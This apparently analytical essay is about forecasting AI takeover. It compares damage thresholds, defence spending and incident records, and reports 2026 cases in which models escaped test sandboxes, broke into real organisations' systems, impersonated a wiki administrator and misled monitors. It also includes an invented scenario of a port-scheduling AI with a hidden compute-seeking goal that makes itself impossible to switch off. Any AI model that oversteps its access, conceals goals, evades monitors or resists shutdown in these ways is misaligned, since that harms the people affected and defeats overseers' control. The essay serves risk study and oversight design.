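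If many AI systems have different aims, it may also be hard for all of them to avoid acting openly too soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 500 systems has a 1% chance of making a premature open grab for power. If they act independently, the chance that none does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But companies usually deploy many copies of the same model. If the 500 systems are copies of only five models, and copies of a model always behave alike, the chance is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how varied the systems are. Some systems might also expose others to get rid of a competitor, and a system that expects its developers to replace it next year has little reason to wait. None of this affects the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which doesn't require anyone to keep a secret.

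People who lose their income or status also tend to protest, which is the main point of Jedlička's August 2026 critique of gradual scenarios. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and strikes by writers who wanted rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to respond differently because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause enough conflict to change how people develop it, an event he calls a "social singularity".

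Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people might use governments and culture to defend their economic power, but think companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence both. Countries that held back could fall behind those that did not, and automated security forces might predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička is right that they say little about conflict, but he overstates his case when he complains that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. They consider whether institutions could restrain one another and give reasons to doubt it.

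Much of this disagreement is about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so protests might change the outcome if they begin while people still do essential work, but might achieve nothing twenty years later. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

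Finally, large shifts of resources leave traces in electricity use, payments and construction. An AI system might not have to hide these traces, because they would look like investment. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a booming economy in which almost all activity goes into building and running computers for purposes that have nothing to do with people. Everyone could see the buildings, and they would count as growth in national statistics.

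### An example: the ports

Both cases have to explain the events in this invented story. A company sells an AI system that schedules ships and clears goods through customs. The company doesn't know that training has left the system with a goal of acquiring as much computing power as it can.

| Years | What happens | What an outsider could see | Recorded losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | A test version rents servers without permission. Engineers notice and retrain it. | A short incident report | $40,000 |
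| 2032–34 | The new version passes every test, and sixty countries adopt it. | Cheaper imports and shorter queues | None. Users save $30 billion a year. |
| 2035 | Customs officers strike, but the ports run without them. A rival proves that the system steers contracts to certain data centres, and the company pays compensation. | Pickets and court papers | $2 billion |
| 2036–38 | Governments dismiss their remaining customs staff. On the system's advice, the company buys power stations and chip factories. | Redundancy notices, company accounts and building sites | None |
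| 2039 | Countries that try to change supplier suffer long delays, and food prices there rise sharply. | Empty shelves, which economists blame on a drought | $600 billion, none of it attributed to AI |
| 2041 | One government orders the system switched off. Ports stop across the continent, and the government gives in within a week. No other government dares to try. | A crisis that everyone attributes to the AI system | $3 trillion |

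The losses pass Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold in 2041, when nobody can remove the system any more. Even if economists had identified the true cause of the shortages in 2039, total losses would have been only about $602 billion. The $2 billion loss in 2035 exceeds the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use for bounded loss of control, but a court has just treated it as an ordinary competition case.

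A sceptic could fairly object that people in this story ignore a great deal. Engineers catch the system renting servers, a court examines its contracts, and anyone can count the power stations. If each of these had an independent 50% chance of leading someone to uncover the system's goal and stop it, the system would have only a one in eight chance of getting past 2038. But the chances are probably not independent, because the savings that make a court lenient in 2035 also encourage governments to dismiss their customs staff a year later.

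Even in the sceptic's account, the early evidence concerns the system's behaviour, contracts and assets, and there are no large losses before 2039. The objections are therefore much stronger reasons to expect a takeover to be visible than to expect it to cause large losses.

The same outcome could also occur without a hidden goal. The company's managers might buy the power stations because they are profitable, and the delays in 2039 might happen because no other supplier knows how to run the ports. An outsider would see the same things, and the governments would be just as dependent. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as disempowerment, but none of the losses would count towards Carlsmith's threshold, because they do not result from flawed objectives.

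### No damage, unrecognised damage and late damage

From 2032 to 2034 the system gains influence without doing any damage, so a forecaster would find no losses even with better accounting. They would need to watch something else, such as whether the ports could still operate without the system.

In 2039 there is plenty of damage, but people blame the weather. Investigators with access to the system's records could correct that mistake, unless the system was trying to mislead them. According to Gibbs, Christiano warned in Toronto that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. An ordinary person might then be unable to tell whether a problem came from AI itself or from a government or technology company abusing AI. People can also wrongly blame AI. Jedlička notes that whether AI really causes a round of layoffs may matter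 less than whom the public holds responsible, so a damage total could include losses AI didn't cause.

By 2041 people know how large the damage is and what caused it, but they can no longer act on the information. This is more plausible than a takeover that never does any damage, and it fits several of the gradual scenarios. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction, for example through pollution, resource depletion or war. Most of that damage could come after people had given up control. Jedlička makes a similar point about fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after societies depended on them.

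Whether damage comes too late to serve as a warning depends on what people can still undo. If the shortages had happened in 2033, the same $600 billion loss could have been a useful one, because the customs officers still had their jobs then.

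## Should spending on defence count as damage?

Damage can also stay low because people pay to keep it low. Suppose that during the 2030s governments and companies spend $1 trillion keeping AI systems in check by guarding data centres, hiring engineers to read AI agents' logs, and buying other AI systems to look for anything odd. Power-seeking AI systems still do $50 billion of damage over the decade. The world would then have reached Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold only if the spending on defence counts as damage.

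Carlsmith counts only damage that results from AI systems seeking power, which partly answers the question. Money that a company spends on monitoring in case a system misbehaves doesn't count if no system ever misbehaves. The cost of rebuilding a network after an AI system has spread through it arguably counts. Much of the trillion in the example would be hard to classify, because the people spending it have seen some misbehaviour and expect more.

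### What Carlsmith's reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy, the funder that Carlsmith worked for, asked outside readers to review his report. He collected the public reviews, with his replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel said he was very unsure what a trillion dollars of damage caused by an AI system would look like. His candidates included wrecked infrastructure, a financial crash and a pandemic, but also a policy that slows economic growth or wastes a lot of resources. A huge defence budget might do both, but he doesn't mention defence and may have been thinking of policies that AI systems bring about themselves.

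Carlsmith agrees that the premise is somewhat ambiguous. Elsewhere in the same exchange, he says he measures AI capabilities against the world of 2021 to allow for a future in which everyone has "amped up their defenses", so that systems that would have been powerful in 2021 gain little. He therefore had a heavily defended world in mind, but he doesn't tell Garfinkel how to count the cost of the defences. Garfinkel would rather skip the damage premise and estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. That avoids the accounting problem, but it leaves forecasters with one less thing to observe before disempowerment.

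The problem gets harder if people defend themselves by force. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) accepted Carlsmith's estimate of 65% for the damage premise but halved Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment. He expected people to stop AI systems that were causing serious harm. His suggestions included AI systems built for cyber defence, a naval blockade of computer shipments and missile strikes on data centres. A missile strike could destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Humans would do that damage on purpose, but only because an AI system had got out of control.

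### Burglar alarms, armies and water filters

Economists have long had to decide how to treat defensive spending. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has published estimates of the cost of crime since 2000, and sorts the costs by whether people incur them in anticipation of crime, as a consequence of it or in response to it. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, give these totals for England and Wales:

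| | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipation** | Alarms, cameras, the running costs of insurance | £6.5 billion |
| **Consequence** | Stolen property, injuries, lost work | £60.8 billion |
| **Response** | Police, courts, prisons | £10.5 billion |

Defence therefore counts as a cost of crime, but it is listed separately so that readers can see how much of the total it makes up. This is useful even for a single type of crime. The consequences of an average burglary cost about £5,500 whether the victim is a household or a business, but businesses spend £3,690 per burglary in anticipation, compared with £1,030 for households. Somebody who looked only at the consequences would conclude that burglary is the same problem for both. The accounts don't show whether businesses spend more because they face more determined burglars, have more to protect, or have insurers that insist on alarms.

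Haslam and colleagues also warn officials not to assume that every cost falls when crime does. People rarely get rid of alarms and cameras after a small drop in crime, so officials valuing such a drop should decide case by case whether to include anticipation costs. Spending on defence against AI could likewise stay high for years after the threat had shrunk. A zero in such accounts can also reflect missing data. The response cost for cybercrime is listed as £0 per offence, partly because the old survey of police time used for the figures had no category for it.

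National accounts count spending on defence as output rather than damage. A security guard's wages add to GDP just as a musician's do, and so would a trillion dollars that a country spent on guarding itself against AI. Nordhaus and Tobin (1972), in *Is Growth Obsolete?*, tried to measure economic welfare instead, and excluded what they called "regrettables". These are things, such as police services and national defence, that people buy only because they need them to get or protect something else. A country without enemies, for example, would lose nothing by not having an army.

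This is a good argument for counting defence against AI as a cost, because people would be better off if they didn't need it. But it is hard to know where to stop. Food is a defence against hunger, and heating is a defence against cold, yet few people would subtract either from a measure of welfare. Nordhaus and Tobin also wanted to know how well off people were, while somebody tracking a takeover wants to know how large the threat is. Spending on defence can be a real cost without being good evidence of the size of the threat.

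Environmental economists use defensive spending as evidence of damage. If a chemical gets into a town's water and families buy filters, the amount they pay indicates how much clean water is worth to them. This estimate is usually too low, because families stop buying filters when another would cost more than it is worth to them, and they put up with the remaining contamination. It can be too high if they also like the taste of filtered water.

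The method also depends on people knowing about the harm. Charles Abdalla, Brian Roach and Donald Epp studied Perkasie, a town in Pennsylvania where an industrial solvent had contaminated the water supply in the late 1980s. They estimated in 1992 that households had spent between about $61,000 and $131,000 on bottled water, filters and other precautions in less than two years. But fewer than half of the households they surveyed knew about the solvent, and the rest had no reason to spend money on avoiding it, however much they drank.

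### A model in which damage never changes

A simple model shows how spending can reveal a threat that damage conceals. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of any real danger. Let T be the damage, in billions of dollars, that AI systems would do if nobody spent anything on defence. If society spends s billion dollars, the damage falls to

damage = T × exp(−s/200)

Each extra billion dollars of spending removes about 0.5% of whatever damage remains. Society chooses s so that damage and spending together are as small as possible, which means that it keeps spending as long as another billion prevents more than a billion of damage. Since 0.5% of $200 billion is $1 billion, it stops when $200 billion of damage is left. This is true however large the threat was to begin with, provided that it was more than $200 billion. The spending needed to get there is

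s = 200 × ln(T/200)

| Undefended threat (T) | Spending | Damage | Damage plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 460 | 200 | 660 |
| 4,000 | 599 | 200 | 799 |
| 10,900 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 29,700 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

A forecaster who measured only damage could not tell a $2 trillion threat from a $30 trillion one. Defence spending does distinguish them, but it grows slowly, by only about $139 billion each time the threat doubles. Damage and spending together pass $1 trillion only when the undefended threat is close to $10.9 trillion, so a forecaster using a trillion-dollar threshold could still miss a threat ten times that size, even after counting all defence spending.

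Damage stays at exactly $200 billion only because of the formula. With a different formula, it might rise somewhat as the threat grew. But as long as people spend more on defence against larger threats, damage will understate how much the threats differ.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a similar curve to estimate how much it is worth spending to make extinction less likely. In his model, part of the risk falls exponentially as spending rises, and the rest cannot be removed. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones finds that in most of his scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP every year, even if people care nothing about future generations. The exceptions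 are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion, so the United States alone would spend a total of more than a trillion dollars by the end of the fourth year, possibly before any AI system had harmed anyone. Jones notes that Americans gave up more than that share during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they lost nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. His figures for AI are much less certain, because nobody knows how much the spending would reduce the risk. He tries values from no effect to removing 99% of the avoidable risk with a single year's GDP. If a government followed his advice, its spending would reflect its estimate of the risk, which could be wrong.

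### When defenders misjudge the threat

Society knows the size of the threat in the simple model. Real defenders have to guess, and they choose their spending to match the guess. The damage depends on the threat they actually face:

| Actual threat | Threat that defenders expect | Spending | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 599 | 200 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 460 | 400 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 599 | 100 |
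| None | 4,000 | 599 | None |
| 4,000 | None | None | 4,000 |
| None | None | None | None |

Defenders who expect a $4 trillion threat spend the same amount whether the threat is real or imaginary, so their budget is a very unreliable measure of danger.

Covert paths cause the opposite problem. Defenders who don't know about a takeover spend nothing to stop it, and the $4 trillion of damage may come only when they can no longer reverse it. Until then both damage and spending are zero, just as they would be if there were no threat. The model fails for an AI adviser that has spent ten years secretly tilting its advice to ministers, though it works for a gang of AI agents that keeps breaking into banks, because the banks will notice and pay for better security.

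Defenders may well know about some threats and not others. A country could spend $600 billion a year on stopping AI systems from breaking into computers and nothing on checking the advice those systems give. Its budget would suggest that its people were alert to the danger, and its losses from break-ins might be small, but neither figure would measure the threat from unchecked advice.

### Paying for fear

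Homeland security in the United States is a real case of enormous spending followed by little damage. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated that the increase in domestic security spending over the following decade totalled more than $1 trillion, including indirect costs such as passengers' time lost in airport queues but excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Terrorists did far less harm in the United States during that decade than on the day of the attacks.

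The defences may have held off a large threat, or frightened people may have overpaid to prevent a small one. Mueller and Stewart make a strong case that people overpaid. They calculated that, to be worth its cost, the extra security would have to stop more than four attacks a day on the scale of the car bomb that failed to explode in New York's Times Square in 2010. A forecaster who counted the trillion dollars spent on that security as damage from terrorism would mostly have measured how afraid people were.

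This test is harder to apply to AI because it needs a typical attack with a known cost, and a takeover would be permanent and has no agreed cost. But forecasters could use it for smaller incidents. If companies were spending $100 billion a year on defence against rogue AI agents, and the average incident cost $10 million, the defences would have to stop 10,000 incidents a year to pay for themselves. Auditors could check whether the companies were blocking close to that many.

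The computer repairs made before the year 2000 are an example of spending on defence before anything had gone wrong. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. The US Department of Commerce put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, and there were few serious failures when the date arrived. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that consultants had exaggerated the problem to sell them. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, although these countries often relied less on old software and could copy repairs that others had paid for.

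Engineers in this case could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, so they didn't have to infer the danger from anybody's budget. AI researchers can do something similar by switching off a safeguard in a closed test environment and watching how a system behaves. This is a more direct way to estimate how dangerous a threat would be without defences than adding up defence spending, but a system that recognises the test may behave well until it is over.

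Fear sometimes leads people to restrict a technology instead of spending more on equipment. Aschenbrenner thinks societies are generally far too cautious about new technology, and points out that governments restricted a Covid-19 vaccine because of extremely rare side effects. If he is right, the main loss from defending against AI might be useful systems that nobody was allowed to build, and that loss would not appear in any security budget. Carlsmith replies that people are sometimes reckless too, and gives the example of experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

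### What else the money buys

Even well-judged spending may have little to do with misaligned AI. A bank's security team may use the same software to stop ordinary criminals, criminals who use AI models, and AI agents acting for purposes of their own. Only the agents' power-seeking is relevant to Carlsmith's threshold, and the bank has no reason to work out how much of the bill that accounts for. Jones's examples of AI risk include both people who use AI to design a deadly virus and superintelligent systems that escape control, so a government that adopted his 1% would also be paying for defence against terrorists.

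Some defences have other benefits, so counting their full cost as damage would overstate the damage. Companies that prepared for the Y2K bug often ended up with newer computers. Similarly, better methods for controlling an AI system could make it more reliable at ordinary work, and customers might pay for that even if they had never heard of AI takeover.

Defensive spending can even make a takeover easier if the money goes to AI defenders. Aschenbrenner expects it to be fairly easy to tell one AI system to fight another, and thinks competition between many systems would keep dangerous ones in check, much as rival countries and companies restrain each other. Carlsmith doubts that people would be happy with the result. If the defending system is also misaligned, people have to control it while it fights, but they also have a reason to give it more autonomy, resources and capabilities so that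 it wins. He regards such arrangements as a temporary fix at best, unless people also learn to align the systems.

Suppose a bank buys an AI system to watch its other AI systems, which requires giving it access to every internal message. After a theft one night, the bank also lets it freeze accounts without asking anyone. The system works so well that the bank dismisses most of its human security staff. Spending on security falls from $80 million a year to $30 million, and losses fall too. Judged by spending and losses, the threat has shrunk, yet a single AI system can now stop every payment the bank makes.

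### Keeping three sets of figures

Counting prevention spending as damage would also change what Carlsmith's threshold means. His 40% chance of disempowerment applies to a world that has let AI systems do a trillion dollars of harm. A world that has spent a trillion dollars on prevention and suffered little harm may be good at defending itself, so 40% would probably be too high for it. A careful society would reach the milestone sooner than a careless one, which is odd for a sign of danger.

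But ignoring the spending discards information, as the model shows. A reasonable compromise is to follow the crime accounts and publish separate series for direct losses, the cost of responding to incidents and the cost of preventing them. Suppose an AI agent that handles orders for a group of hospitals copies itself onto the computers of four suppliers. The suppliers lose $20 million in computing time and missed sales. They and the hospitals then spend $300 million shutting down and rebuilding their networks. Over the next three years, other hospitals spend $2 billion monitoring their own agents.

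If a newspaper reported $2.3 billion of AI damage, that figure would be well over Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control, mostly because it includes spending on precautions by hospitals where nothing had happened. Reporting only the $20 million of direct harm would leave out the cost of removing the agent, which was fifteen times as high.

Reporting damage and defence spending separately also helps show when defences have got worse. Suppose that in the model each billion dollars removes only 0.25% of the remaining damage, half as much as before. Faced with a $2 trillion threat, society now spends $644 billion and suffers $400 billion of damage, for a total of $1,044 billion. With the original defences, a threat of about $13.6 trillion would produce the same total, but only $200 billion of it would be damage. Readers need the damage figure to tell these cases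 apart. This works only if defenders have judged the threat correctly, so it doesn't help if the takeover is covert.

Of the three series, response costs may be the most useful for tracking misaligned power-seeking, because people normally have to find something before they respond to it. They can overreact to a false alarm, but a particular incident is easier to investigate than a general sense of danger. Response costs can also reveal dependence, since switching off an AI system costs far more if people can't do its work themselves. This is one reason to be interested in a forecasting question that uses that cost as its threshold. However, a high cost doesn't necessarily indicate misalignment, because a harmless system that runs every port would be just as expensive to switch off as a hostile one.

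One workable rule for separating the series is to count spending as a response if it ends once a particular incident is resolved, and as prevention if it would continue anyway. Separate columns are also easier to correct. For instance, the Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* amendments use a 2025 survey of police activity to update the cost of police responses, and still list defensive expenditure in a separate column. Prevention would be the hardest series to compile for AI, because so much of the spending also protects against human criminals.

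A forecaster who needs a single number could add direct losses to the cost of responding to confirmed incidents, and report prevention spending separately. The imaginary world of the 2030s has lost $50 billion, so under this rule it would reach the trillion-dollar threshold only if about $950 billion of its defence spending had gone on containing AI systems that people had caught seeking power.

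## Do incidents and near misses give warning of a covert takeover?

Nobody can count the cost of responding to an incident until someone has found it. In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests. The known losses were far below all the damage thresholds above, but the evidence of misaligned behaviour was unusually good. Incident records may therefore be a better early milestone than financial damage, though they include only incidents that someone noticed and chose to report.

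### What goes into a record

The best-known public list of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, whose editors compile it largely from news reports, so it may miss incidents that journalists never hear about. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The entries range from deepfakes and fraud to crashes involving driverless cars. Many are cases of misuse or error, and the annual total doesn't separate these from misaligned behaviour.

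Some developers must also report to governments. California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit deception. The European Union's Code of Practice asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of its developer's computers. A breach that injures nobody might therefore count in Europe but not in California. Stix and colleagues warn that without a common definition, officials could both raise false alarms and miss early warning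 shots.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sorts incidents by behaviour instead of harm. In a June progress report, METR (2026) graded incidents by deceptiveness and by "overreach", which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. An agent that lied to its supervisor about a finished task could get a high grade for deceptiveness even if the lie did no harm.

### The intrusions of 2026

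On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within two days it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises in which they were meant to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of data. The models had been told they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. The earliest case dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

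In September, Anthropic described a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It happened in January, but the first search missed it because it left out a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

| Case | How it came to light | Reported harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three intrusions, from April | Anthropic's own review in July | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of data, malicious code run on 15 computers | Pauses in testing and some training, live monitoring, stricter rules for outside testers |
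| Anthropic, fourth intrusion, January | Anthropic's preparation of files for METR in August | Break-ins at outside organisations | A search of about 481 million transcripts |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | The institute's own report, 4 August | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs | Internet access no longer standard in its cyber tests |
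| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Compromised accounts on four services | A two-week pause in some training, a Senate investigation |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An automatic alert within 15 minutes | Contact with an outside chatbot | A wider pause until 1 October, then training without internet access |

The details of the British test come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

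The September case at OpenAI was the quickest to come to light. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it appeared, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and gave the end date of the pause in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. By late October it had stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also had its strongest models attack the new defences. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model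 training environment*.

An incident can be discovered long before it is disclosed. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian health statistics site in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI agents also used an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator. Moody writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. An outside forecaster who relied on published incidents would have counted too few in June.

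Anthropic describes the harm in terms of credentials and data and gives no dollar figure. If there had been ten intrusions costing $10 million each, the total of $100 million would be about 7% of Stix and colleagues' threshold for a single event and 0.01% of Carlsmith's. Yet the cases prompted action long before any damage threshold would have. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, and a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the cases on 30 September, where METR's president testified (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

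### Error or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic called its three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe the systems they attacked were simulated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic had told Congress much the same in a letter and later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

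By September Anthropic had changed its view of the cases. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that other organisations' computers then installed. Researchers restarted the model from various points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was reckless about causing harm.

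Anyone who classified the three cases in July using the company's account would have recorded them as errors, but in September would have recorded them as misalignment. Any figure for the share of incidents caused by misalignment therefore depends on the quality of the investigations behind it, and an editor working from news reports can't rerun the model to check the cause.

The cases are also only weak evidence of the kind of power-seeking that could lead to a takeover. The models gained access that nobody meant them to have, but Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing any goal beyond the exercise.

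### What a quiet year could mean

If a company reports 40 incidents one year and 10 the next, its models may have become safer or better at hiding misbehavior, or the company may have looked less carefully.

Monitoring can be weak even at companies that take it seriously. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had run, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out an eleven-month gap in one of the company's chemical and biological classifiers that the company had failed to notice earlier.

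New monitors don't entirely solve the problem. Anthropic used its three main cases to test monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of its four cases, yet it took about seven months to find the one from January. A system trying to hide could presumably stay undetected for longer.

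In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR researchers reviewed that part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

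The review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing. Still, the reviewers' reasoning implies that if models are safe mostly because they can't yet do much harm, past years without serious incidents are poor evidence that more capable successors will be safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives further reason for concern about this.

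### Adjusting for use and detection

More use of AI will usually produce more incidents, even if the systems stay the same. More monitoring will also raise the count. A forecaster can adjust for both by estimating a rate:

incidents per million tasks = incidents found ÷ (millions of tasks × chance of detecting an incident)

The chance of detection is the share of tasks that monitors check, multiplied by the chance that they recognise an incident when they see one. Here is an invented example:

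| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Share of tasks checked | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of recognising an incident | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| **Incidents found** | **40** | **320** | **96** |
| Estimated incidents, including those missed | 400 | 800 | 2,400 |
| **Estimated incidents per million tasks** | **40** | **20** | **30** |

In year 2 the number of incidents found rises eightfold, although each task is only half as likely to go wrong as in year 1. In year 3 the number found falls by 70% because the systems have learned to hide what they do, even though they have become worse. A forecaster who didn't know this would still assume that each incident had a 50% chance of being recognized, estimate a rate of 3 incidents per million tasks, and wrongly conclude that the systems had improved.

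Real incident rates are hard to compare even without concealment. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, or about 4 in 100,000. In the UK institute's test of Mythos 5, nine of 43 runs, or 21%, involved unsanctioned actions. The second rate is about 5,000 times the first, but the institute counted several kinds of unsanctioned action and had deliberately given a very capable model internet access. A useful denominator would include only runs in which a similar model had a similar opportunity to misbehave.

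The chance of recognition is the hardest number to estimate. A company can test its monitors on known cases, as Anthropic did, but its monitors caught two out of three, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%. Known cases are also probably easier to detect than the rest, because somebody has already found them.

Another way to estimate the total number of incidents is to compare two independent searches, as biologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the first search finds 20 incidents, the second finds 30, and 10 appear in both, then the second search found half of the first search's incidents. It probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of around 60. Anthropic's first search found three cases, and its second, much larger search found those three and the one from January. The same calculation gives a total of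 four, all of which have already been found.

But the two searches weren't independent. Both relied on AI systems to read transcripts, and reasoning that misleads one reader could mislead the other. The larger search also began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look. That is a sensible way to look for break-ins, but it would probably miss an AI adviser that was tilting its advice to ministers, because the adviser needs access only to the ministers.

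### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) interpret the same events more hopefully. They point out that the agents' misbehaviour became public while it was far from causing serious harm, that the agents were bad at hiding their traces, and that the public reaction was fierce. They see this as evidence that AI risks grow gradually enough for people to respond, provided companies invest in controlling their agents. They also admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

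Anthropic's follow-up tests give their view some support. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may be weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet. But engineers at least learned from the incident what to test for.

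Other industries have saved many lives by learning from near misses. In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA aircraft hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report such events confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly.

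Nuclear power has a similar history. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. Operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake in 1979, and part of the reactor core melted. Later that year, American power companies founded an institute to share lessons between plants.

AI companies could copy some of this by reporting confidentially to an independent body, agreeing on definitions and publishing how many tasks their systems perform, much as airlines record flights. METR has made a start with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that competing companies currently find it very hard to share details privately,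 for social and legal reasons, and that their public reports are often too vague for others to learn much from. She also notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. This makes an AI near miss harder to measure than one in aviation, where a pilot can report how close the aircraft came to the ground.

Other conditions are harder to reproduce with AI. Mountains and valves don't adapt to inspections, but a model trained on past incidents may learn only to avoid detection. Because of this risk, Anthropic modified the monitor it uses during training so that it wouldn't give models an incentive to evade it. Pilots also have a strong reason to report dangerous approaches, since they will be on board the next flight. A misaligned AI system has no such reason to report itself, and it may be the only witness.

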